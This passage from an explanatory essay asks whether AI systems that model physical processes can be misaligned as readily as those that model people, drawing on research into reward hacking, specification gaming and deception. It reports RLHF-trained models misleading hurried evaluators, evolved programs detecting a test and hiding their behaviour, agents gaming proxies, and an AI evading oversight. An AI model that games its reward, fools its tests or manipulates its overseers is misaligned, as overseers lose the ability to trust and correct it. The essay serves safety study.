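# Whether AI models of physical systems can be misaligned as easily as models of people

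## The assumption that physical models are safer, and how to test it

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm their makers did not intend. A recurring idea in the field is that a system's danger depends partly on what it models. On this view, a physical-system model, which predicts or controls something like a machine, a power grid or the atmosphere, should worry people less than a system with a human model, meaning knowledge of how people think, judge and behave.

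One AI system might forecast the load on a power grid, which is the electricity that all customers together will draw from hour to hour, while another predicts which message a person will approve of. The first is routine work for utilities. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists forecasting among the core responsibilities of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, discusses a system similar to the second, a learned model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

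Many people understandably expect the load forecaster to be safer than the approval predictor. The operator can compare a forecast for Tuesday with Tuesday's meter readings. Load has a definite value in megawatts, whereas approval is at best a proxy for what is good for the person who gives it. A system that predicts approval well also has much of the knowledge needed to manipulate people, which is one reason Kumar and Garrabrant want more work on AI designs without human models.

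Several research programmes rest on related but different intuitions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a model that would be trained only on science, engineering and mathematics and so be much less able to trick people. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would draw inferences and answer questions on any subject without pursuing goals. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called for systems that learn from sensory input and are safe by construction, unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning (extra training afterwards). AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, lists industrial process control and robotics among its intended uses.

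A load forecaster differs from a persuasive chatbot in what it knows about, whether it acts, and how engineers built it, and usually in general ability too. Because these are separate differences, a fair comparison would match a model of a physical system with a model of people that has similar skill and similar power to act.

### The basic terms, in one building

A controller that keeps a building at a set temperature can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated house in Brussels with a floor area of 192 square metres and underfloor heating supplied by a heat pump. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets how hard the heat pump works.

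A *controller* is a system whose outputs are actions on the world. A *predictor* outputs only forecasts, such as an estimate of tomorrow's outdoor temperature. The same machine often contains both. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, which makes it useful for planning. One of the controllers for the Brussels house works this way. It predicts the effect of different heating plans over the next 24 hours, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then plans again.

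A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. For an old thermostat, an engineer writes the policy by hand, such as switching on below 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, the system learns its policy by trial and error. The learned policies for the Brussels house are small neural networks. Each takes in 27 numbers, including the time of day, the weather forecast and the distance to the comfort limits, and outputs a setting for the heat pump.

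Trial and error needs a score, and that score is the *reward*. Liebeskind and colleagues used

reward = −(energy used) − *w* × (degrees outside the comfort band),

where the weight *w* sets how much a degree of discomfort counts against energy. A predictor normally trains on something simpler, the *training loss*, a number that measures the gap between its forecasts and what the records show. Training a controller pushes the reward up, and training a predictor pushes the loss down.

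Reward and loss are usually *proxies*, computable stand-ins for what the designers want. For example, people in a building want to be comfortable, but comfort is hard to measure directly. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) scores it by air temperature, with a penalty for every degree below 20 or above 26, because measures that include humidity and air movement need sensors that the test building lacks. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) uses an estimate of the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied, and ignores it when it falls below 20% or when the building is empty. Both choices are sensible, but neither quantity is the same as comfort. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, and so end up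 with "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

The discomfort weight *w* shows how much such a choice can matter. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve values between 0.02 and 2, and at the low end the best-scoring policy is not to heat at all. In the study's two-week tests, outside summer, keeping the house properly warm took about 2.1 kilowatt-hours per square metre, for a penalty of roughly 101 points. Leaving the heat pump off produced 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort, an average of seven degrees outside the permitted band. At *w* = 0.02 the penalty for that discomfort is only 48 points, so leaving the heat pump off scores better. At *w* = 2 the penalty would be 4,780 points, and the learned policies keep the discomfort to about 13 or 14 degree-hours.

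A policy that practised in an occupied home could leave the family cold, so training usually takes place in a *simulator*, a program that imitates the building. A simulator is always simpler than the real building. In a teaching model of a thermostat from NetLogo, a software package for simple simulations, the heater gives its full output as soon as it comes on, while real heaters need time to warm up. A policy trained on this model would tend to switch a real heater on too late.

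*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. The Brussels policies never trained on summer days, because the house has no cooling, so a hot August would be new to them. Load-forecasting models have the same problem with rare weather. The *Load Forecasting Initiative*, a project of the power industry research institute EPRI, describes modern methods as accurate on average but weak in extreme events such as Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Verdict reports that during a heatwave on 22 May 2024, an older model at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec predicted the usual drop in demand. Demand did not drop, and an operator had to intervene.

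### When an error counts as misalignment

*Misalignment* means that a competent system systematically pursues or optimises something other than what its designers intended. A forecast that misses a heatwave is a failure, but it would be odd to say that the forecaster was pursuing the wrong goal.

Researchers differ on what counts as misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. By that definition, an AI agent that burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. The paper defines "knowing" broadly enough to include biases that work more like instincts. It is about AI at or above the level of highly skilled adults, and the question of what such a system knows may well have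 an answer. The question has much less of an answer for the Brussels heating policy, a network with two layers of 256 units. Systems of that kind are more practical to assess by their behaviour, mainly with three tests.

The divergence has to be *systematic*. Statisticians split the average squared error of a repeated measurement into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

If the target is 21 degrees and the room ends up at 20, 22, 20 and 22 on successive days, the bias is zero and the variance is 1. If the room ends up at 18 every day, the variance is zero and the squared bias is 9. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to language models. It treats bias as a sign of misalignment and variance as closer to an industrial accident, and reports that errors become less consistent the longer a model reasons.

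The main measure, the share of error that comes from variance, needs careful interpretation. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is completely inconsistent, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, and would still score 1 if it erred less often. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. A heating controller that behaved properly on eight days and cheated in an identical way on every ninth would therefore look like pure noise. Anyone applying the test has to check whether the errors resemble each other.

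A model counts as misaligned only if it is still competent. OpenAI, for example, trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent steered skilfully in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Finally, *more optimisation* must worsen the divergence or leave it in place. Longer training or a better search method fixes ordinary incompetence but not a wrong target, and may only make the system better at reaching that target. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds a formal definition on a related idea.

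If the house has a noisy thermometer, whose readings scatter half a degree either side of the true temperature, the controller sometimes heats too much and sometimes too little. These misses have no consistent direction, and averaging a few readings shrinks them, so this is plain error. If the thermometer instead always reads two degrees too high, the controller keeps the room exactly two degrees too cold. More training doesn't help, because the gap doesn't affect the reward. By the three tests this system is misaligned, since it regulates the thermometer's reading and the designers wanted it to regulate the room's temperature. The term describes the kind of failure rather than its severity, so it applies even though a technician can fix the fault in five minutes.

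A badly trained controller that overheats the bedroom in the morning and leaves it cold at night fails the test of competence, and further training should improve it. Some of these errors remain even in careful work. Liebeskind and colleagues trained five copies of one learner from different random starts at *w* = 2, and the discomfort averaged 13 degree-hours with a standard deviation of nearly 6.

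In the same study, the house stays cold at two settings of *w*, for different reasons. At *w* = 0.07, the controller that plans 24 hours ahead leaves the heating off, although the study's formula gives a penalty of about 168 points for a cold house and about 102 for a warm one. The learned policies do heat at that weight. The planner's short horizon limits how far ahead it can weigh energy against comfort, and a longer one would presumably lead it to turn the heating on, so this is an error of ability. At *w* = 0.02, the cold house is the best-scoring result, so a better optimiser would also leave the house cold. The researchers chose that weight to map the trade-off between energy and comfort, but a designer who chose it hoping for a warm house would have a misaligned controller.

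Finally, suppose the house has warm-air vents and the thermometer hangs beside one of them. The reward rises as the reading nears 21 degrees and falls with energy use. A policy could learn to open only that vent, for a few seconds at a time, so that the thermometer showed 21 while the room stayed at 15. This controller would meet all three tests, because the room would be cold every day, the reading would stay within a fraction of a degree of the target, and more training would cut the bursts of warm air further and make the room even colder.

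*Defining AI wireheading* describes a larger-scale parallel, in which an AI system tasked with raising air pressure builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them. The essay counts this as wireheading because the system manipulates a narrow channel of measurement and leaves the thing measured alone. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure would also be a failure of alignment, but the barometers would be reading correctly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes a reward that captures the intention poorly from interference with the measurement itself. The unheated house at *w* = 0.02 is an example of a poor reward, since the thermometer is accurate but the formula is bad, while warming the thermometer interferes with the measurement.

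### What "as easily" asks

Whether models of physical systems can be misaligned "as easily" as models of people is three questions: how readily misalignment arises, how readily people notice it, and how much harm it does.

The warmed thermometer failure arises wherever the layout of the vents allows it and the controller is rewarded for the reading. In a family home it would last perhaps an hour, because the people who live there can feel the cold whatever the thermometer reads. In an unstaffed vaccine store, the same controller with the same reward might run for weeks until somebody tested the stock. The failure has the same origin in both places, but in the store it is much harder to notice and far more expensive.

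How much harm a model does depends heavily on what people connect it to. A bad load forecast is harmless if nobody uses it. But ERCOT has to balance supply and demand in real time for more than 27 million customers, and an operator who schedules power plants using a bad forecast may run short of power. The message predictor likewise does little harm if it sits unused, but it could do a great deal if another program uses it to choose what millions of people read.

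Arguments about one of the three questions therefore do not settle the others. For instance, Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models is largely about detection and how bad the worst outcomes could be. Their case could be right even if physical objectives are just as easy to get wrong.

### The premises

The claim that a physical-system model is inherently safer draws on several premises, and its defenders do not always state them:

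1. People can write a physical goal down exactly.
2. Simulators, including those that a neural network learns from recorded data, match reality wherever a policy ends up.
3. Sensors report the truth, even when a controller's reward depends on what they report.
4. A correct objective in training produces the right goal in use.
5. A forecaster has no objective that could go wrong.
6. A system that models only physical things knows nothing about people, and so cannot deceive them.

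## The case for keeping models of people out of an AI system

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for keeping models of people out of AI systems. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Much of the safety research of the time instead relied on models of people. Human values are hard to write down, so a designer can have the system learn them from what people say, choose and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that this teaches the system a proxy for those values, the verdict of a reviewer with limited time and information.

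### Less independent audits

The main example is an AGI system that has to design mass transit for a new city. The engineers are fairly sure, though not certain, that the AGI is safe. They run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data about a made-up city, and then on stranger data to see whether it still works well. Its designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

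Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system modelled people. If it only knew about trains, land and passenger flows, then a design that looks good to the planners probably looks good because it is good. A system that also knows how planners judge designs can also win approval by producing whatever they tend to accept. Good designs and designs that planners accept usually overlap, but where they differ, the planners' approval is no longer much evidence of quality. The planners have lost an independent audit, meaning a check by a judge whose weaknesses the system has not learned.

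Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and planners pass a good design 90% of the time. Let *b* be the share of bad designs that they pass by mistake. Then

chance that a passed design is good = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *b*).

For 1,000 designs, the formula gives:

| Invented example | System does not know the planners' blind spots (*b* = 10%) | System has learned them (*b* = 60%) |
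|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Bad designs that pass | 50 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| All designs that pass | 500 | 750 |
| Chance that a passed design is good | 90% | 60% |

The planners are equally careful in both columns, and the system produces the same number of good designs. But the approval rate rises from 50% to 75%, so anyone who watched only the approvals would conclude that the system had improved. If *b* reached 90%, the planners would approve good and bad designs at the same rate, so approval would no longer help distinguish between them.

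The result also depends on how rare good designs are. If there are ten bad designs for every good one, a design that passes has a 50% chance of being good when *b* is 10%, and about a 14% chance when *b* is 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant make the related point that people should expect a system that models humans to fool them to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

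A second opinion helps only if it has different weaknesses, so a second planner with the same training and blind spots would add very little. A more useful check might be a simulation of passenger flows that the system had never been exposed to. In the right-hand column, if that check passed 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, regardless of what the planners thought of them, it would raise the chance that the design is good from 60% to 93%.

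*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of rewarding answers that score highly on a learned model of human ratings. The models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to judge which answer was correct. Training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 65% with one reward, and from 47% to 70% with another, which was built from votes on a public site where people compare chatbots. Overall approval rose by 6 and 9 percentage points respectively, but the answers became hardly any more correct.

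After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Before training, an argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting answer B, which evaluators easily noticed. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the human-based reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

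The models were small and the judges were hurried, whereas a city's planners would have months, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But it is large enough to matter. In the invented example, a rise in *b* from 41% to 65% would lower the value of a pass from 69% to 58%.

### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider what happens if researchers have a sound theory of safe AGI but make a mistake when they build it. A bug changes how a system uses its knowledge. If that knowledge includes what people like and dislike, the system could use it to produce something people would particularly hate. Their toy example is an objective with a plus sign where there should be a minus. With this fault, a puzzle-solving system would avoid solving puzzles, whereas a system that had learned human preferences would act against those preferences.

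OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in the same year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps a model's output close to ordinary language. With both signs flipped, the model stayed fluent but optimised for negative sentiment, and the researchers called the result "maximally bad output".

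The case supports the argument, but a physical objective can go wrong in the same way. If its sign were flipped, the reward for the Brussels heating controller would increase with wasted energy and with deviation from the comfort band, and running the heat pump flat out would cause both. The controller needs no knowledge of people to do this, because the designers already put what people dislike into the formula. The harm would be more limited, though, because the house can get only as hot as the heat pump allows and the family would notice within hours. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is about the very worst outcomes, which they expect to depend on detailed knowledge of people.

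Manipulation is the most serious risk from bugs in models of people. A good psychological model makes it easier to hack into a secure system, hide an activity from the people in charge or talk them out of an objection, because it helps predict the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will overlook. Turning a model of people into a tool for manipulating them may also take only a small change. If a program can predict how a planner will react to a message, it needs only a search over possible messages to find the one that produces a chosen reaction.

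Threats are a different problem, since they arise when the system has learned people's values correctly. If a powerful system cares about the residents of a city, an outsider can threaten the residents to control the system. With a system that controls trains, an outsider could only threaten to disrupt the timetable, and a system with no idea of other people's intentions could not understand the threat.

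Two smaller arguments concern what the system might contain. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". A system that predicts people may also be more likely to contain parts that behave like agents with their own goals, because people are such agents, although Kumar and Garrabrant think the increase is small. Both arguments require a model detailed enough to resemble a person, so they have little bearing on a system whose only information about people is how many take the 8:15 train.

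### STEM AI

STEM AI, the science-only design meant to make a model less able to trick people, would follow this advice. In the version that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in 2020, developers would both restrict the model's training and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal computations, to check that those computations concerned only its subjects.

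Hubinger does not consider STEM AI safe in itself. The best possible solver of scientific problems would probably still have reasons to act against people. For example, it could solve more problems if it took over computers that people use for other things. STEM AI is therefore probably not *outer aligned*, meaning that perfectly pursuing its training objective would not be good for people. *Inner alignment* concerns what the trained model actually ends up pursuing. If training and inspection could keep the model from relentlessly pursuing its training objective, the system might still be safe overall, and Hubinger thinks the absence of human models could make this easier.

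Restricting a model to subjects such as engineering is not quite enough, because it could design a second model as part of its work, and the second model might consider people. Hubinger therefore also wants developers either to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or to make sure that any such search is limited to the immediate task and ignores later consequences.

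Hubinger thinks that confining STEM AI to science could greatly limit its usefulness, but that problems such as protein folding are valuable enough that this might not matter. A bigger drawback is that STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about people or what they want. It might speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without matching progress on safety. Hubinger suggests using it for projects that might help safety indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but doubts how far that would work.

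The proposal also assumes that developers can choose what a system learns about. Kumar and Garrabrant note that a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Today's large language models learn from such text, so a STEM AI would have to be built from something else.

### What leaving people out would cost

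Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list several difficulties, one of which appears in the transit example. A transit system serves passengers, and it is hard to see how anyone could state the task without saying something about where they live, when they travel and how long they will wait. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who wrote them. An explicit objective, like the comfort formulas for buildings, also usually leaves something out.

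It is also unclear how to use a working system that knows nothing about people. If a machine could prove theorems or arrange atoms precisely, somebody would still have to use its results to make the future better. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, described the drawback more generally in a reply to the essay. People want only a few of the ways a system could behave, and each bit of information about what they want rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty bits would cut about a million possible behaviours down to one. A general rule such as "prefer plans with small side effects" provides only a few bits. The most useful systems will be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems will understand people very well. On this view, a system kept ignorant of people will lose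 out to its competitors.

How much a system has to know about people depends on what it is for, so the objection is strong for a general assistant and much weaker for narrow physical tasks. The operator of a load forecaster, for example, can specify what counts as a good forecast without describing anyone's values.

Shah made the same point in a conversation with Garrabrant in 2021. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and less on the source of its training feedback, so a system that people train to do physics will mostly learn physics. Garrabrant replied that in popular safety methods, people also oversee how the system reasons, and that this oversight brings in a lot of information about people even when the task does not.

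Shah agreed, and added that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people. If engineers score a bridge design only by whether a test bridge stands, the system learns about bridges, but if they also score every step of its reasoning, it learns what engineers find convincing. Using numbers made up for illustration, Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a sales system, because a sales system has to learn about people anyway.

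Anyone building something like STEM AI would want to check its reasoning, because a system that developed its own way of thinking by trial and error may think in ways nobody can follow. But checking the reasoning during training teaches the system about its checkers, giving it some of the knowledge the design was supposed to keep out.

Garrabrant did not deny the drawbacks of avoiding human models. By 2021 his main reason for avoiding them had changed to what inspectors might be able to detect inside a system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that reasons honestly about its overseers from one that is trying to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of people would therefore be easier to enforce than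 a ban on manipulation alone. This is a better argument than the claim that human models automatically lead to manipulation, but it depends on inspection tools that Garrabrant described as decades away.

Garrabrant made only modest claims for the plan. The dangers of unfamiliar reasoning differ in kind from the dangers of manipulation, so he wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce both. Shah thought the usual approach, with human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work as Garrabrant's plan. They disagreed less about the risk. Shah agreed that a science-only system would probably be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more capable than people. A far more capable science-only system worried him more than one that modeled people, because if it had goals of its own, it might want resources, study the people who controlled them, and learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed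 that nobody should rely on a science-only system forever.

Shah also supported steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, at least where developers have the choice. So one of the research programme's main critics accepts a mild version of the intuition behind it.

### Whether deception needs a model of the deceived

The case for leaving models of people out of an AI system is strongest if a system that knows nothing about people cannot deceive them. Whether it can depends on what counts as deception.

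In *strategic deception*, an agent predicts what an observer will conclude from its behaviour and chooses behaviour that leads to a false conclusion. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* studies this with simulated agents that have a theory of mind, meaning a model of how another agent thinks. A sender predicts what a receiver will infer from its actions, and acts to reveal less or to mislead. Deception was not written into the reward, but came from planning with a model of the receiver. This kind of deception requires such a model, because the sender could not otherwise have worked out what to do.

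But many things mislead without any plan. A hoverfly that looks like a wasp doesn't know what birds believe. It looks that way because birds ate more of its plainer relatives, while the wasp-like ones survived. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* uses game theory to analyse such cases and finds the same pattern from molecules to human societies. Mimicry can be advantageous wherever one party has information that another lacks. Training an AI system is also a selection process, since it keeps whatever scored well.

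*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs. In one well-known case, Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, the software paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they appeared dead during the test and copied quickly afterwards.

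Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy faster than its parent afterward. Ofria eventually fixed this by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting programs that copied faster than their ancestors. The programs had no model of Ofria and little model of anything else. Repeatedly removing the ones the test caught was enough to produce programs that evaded it.

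The same collection describes small wheeled robots with blue lights, whose controllers evolved to find food and avoid poison. Some groups came to use the blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up next to the poison. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including a case in which an AI system got past human oversight of a physical manipulation task. With one exception, it leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive, so most of these behaviours turned up while researchers were working on something else.

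Evolved programs and robots fooled a simple test and each other, which is easier than fooling a person. The board game Stratego is a harder test. Each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it meets an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a system trained entirely by playing against itself. It used no human games and did not calculate which pieces its opponent was likely to hold. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players.

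DeepNash bluffed in some of these matches. In one, it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's 8 as if the Scout were a 10, the highest rank. Believing this, the opponent brought up the Spy, a weak piece that can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. Self-play can produce bluffing without any knowledge of human psychology. If only strong pieces chased, opponents would do best to run from every chaser, and then a weak piece could chase safely too. Training rewards a mixture of real and bluffed chases that no opponent can easily exploit.

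This shows that a system can deceive people without having learned anything about people in particular, though it may still need some model of an opponent. DeepNash's inputs include what is publicly known about its own pieces, which is roughly what the other player knows about them, and its network may have learned more than its designers put in. A later Stratego system, Ataraxos, has a separate network for estimating hidden information. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), that network also learned from self-play. A science-only AI trained in competitive games, or against an automatic inspector, could presumably learn to bluff in the same way.

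Kumar and Garrabrant concede part of this. Even if a transit-design system has no model of humans, its engineers will audit its designs, reject the bad ones, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the audit misses. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" because the selection happens between versions of the system, not within its training.

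In the invented example, 450 of the 500 good designs pass the first round, and so do 50 of the 500 bad ones. If the engineers threw away the failures and asked the same system for more designs, a pass would still mean a 90% chance of a good design, however often they repeated this. Debugging, however, changes the system. Suppose that of the 450 bad designs the planners caught, the repairs make 150 good, leave 150 visibly bad, and only hide the flaw in the other 150. There are now 650 good designs, of which 585 pass, and 200 bad designs that pass. The system has improved, but a pass now means only about a 75% chance of a good design.

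Kumar and Garrabrant answer that this pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside training. That is reasonable when people audit by hand, since a team might do a few dozen rounds of debugging while training makes a great many small adjustments. It stops being true once engineers automate the audit and use its result as the reward.

The programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment came close to this. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. After training, the students accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and they could pass all of the tests a student wrote, although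 the model had never seen those tests.

No person rated anything during that training. The model started from code that people wrote, so it already contained some information about programmers, and the researchers chose the two tests because they resembled what people check. But an engineer who writes a short list of checks for a controller or a simulator may set up similar training by accident, by rewarding the system for passing the first checks that come to mind.

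## Physical goals that are written down exactly and still gamed

A formula for a physical goal can be precise and still leave out part of what its designers want. The premise that people can write such goals down exactly rests on the fact that speed, temperature and joint angle have units, and anyone with the right instrument can check them. An engineer may therefore feel more confident rewarding a controller for meeting physical targets than for winning approval. When a policy scores well on the stated objective but fails the intended one, researchers call it *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* if the objective is a reward in reinforcement learning.

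### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the result worse.

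One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives the robot more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have the other two cleaned.

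It can be hard to tell a safe reward from a hackable one. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a reward that treats them as equal is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

The main theorem concerns policies that can vary smoothly, for example from cleaning the attic 70% of the time to 71%. If the available policies include every small adjustment around some starting point, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same is true when considering only policies that are already close to the best.

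A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so every reward function defines a direction of increasing reward in the space of policies. Unless two reward functions have exactly the same direction, some small change in policy increases one reward and decreases the other.

If the system can only choose from a fixed list of policies, that step may not be on the list. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite list, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line, a condition the original proof left out. The result guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so the designer still has to find it.

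The proof applies equally whether the reward is about degrees or approval, so the theorem doesn't support the idea that physical rewards are safer. Its standard is also very strict, since one misordered pair of policies makes a reward hackable, however unlikely training is to find that pair. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the condition too restrictive and start instead from a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. Researchers can therefore look for hacking in experiments.

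### Better optimisers, worse results

The best-known early case is OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing. While circling, the boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same reward would probably not have produced the circling on a course without a lagoon or with the targets laid out differently. Designers therefore have to judge a reward together with the environment in which the system will earn it.

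Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as the optimiser improves. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained neural networks on each proxy, with the largest a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest, and measured the true reward. More capable policies often had higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

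In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes without much acceleration, but the proxy measures the average speed of all the cars instead of commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so highway traffic never had to make room.

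To see why this scores well, suppose 20 cars are on a five-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 23 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 25 and the average speed rises to 23.8. Those 20 drivers each save about 17 seconds, but the passenger on the ramp never arrives. Average speed and average commute time are both exact physical quantities that a city could measure.

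Comparing the two rewards beforehand might not have revealed the problem to a designer. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the experiments, including some where hacking occurred, although the correlation was negative in this merging task. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

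Only some of this evidence is about physical goals. Three of the five harmful proxies came from traffic, but the pandemic proxy ignored political cost. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk and counted as misaligned only because the researchers had chosen the cost of treatment as the true goal. Four of the nine proxies did no harm, so a flawed reward does not always lead to hacking.

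### A humanoid that creeps, twists and keeps both feet down

The researchers in that study built the flaws in deliberately. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes faults that turned up during an attempt to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. The robot is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy controls 11 joints in the legs and waist and was trained in four stages over about 14 hours on a laptop. This is one author's account of one simulated robot and one training lineage, so it cannot show how common such faults are. It does show in detail how they can arise without errors in the simulator's physics or false sensor readings.

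The first fault concerns speed. If *c* is the speed that the operator commands and *v* is the robot's actual speed, a common reward is

reward = exp(−(*v* − *c*)² / σ²),

a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that reaches 1 when the speeds match. Bora set σ to 0.5 metres per second. When the command is to stand still, *c* is zero. The reward is then 0.96 at a speed of 0.1 metres per second and still 0.85 at 0.2, although a robot moving at 0.2 would travel 12 metres in a minute.

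The trouble is that the curve is flat at the top. For small speeds the loss of reward is about *v*²/σ², which here is 4*v*². Suppose that creeping forward has some slight advantage, for example because small steps make it easier to balance, and that this advantage grows in proportion to speed, as *bv*. The net gain is

*bv* − 4*v*²,

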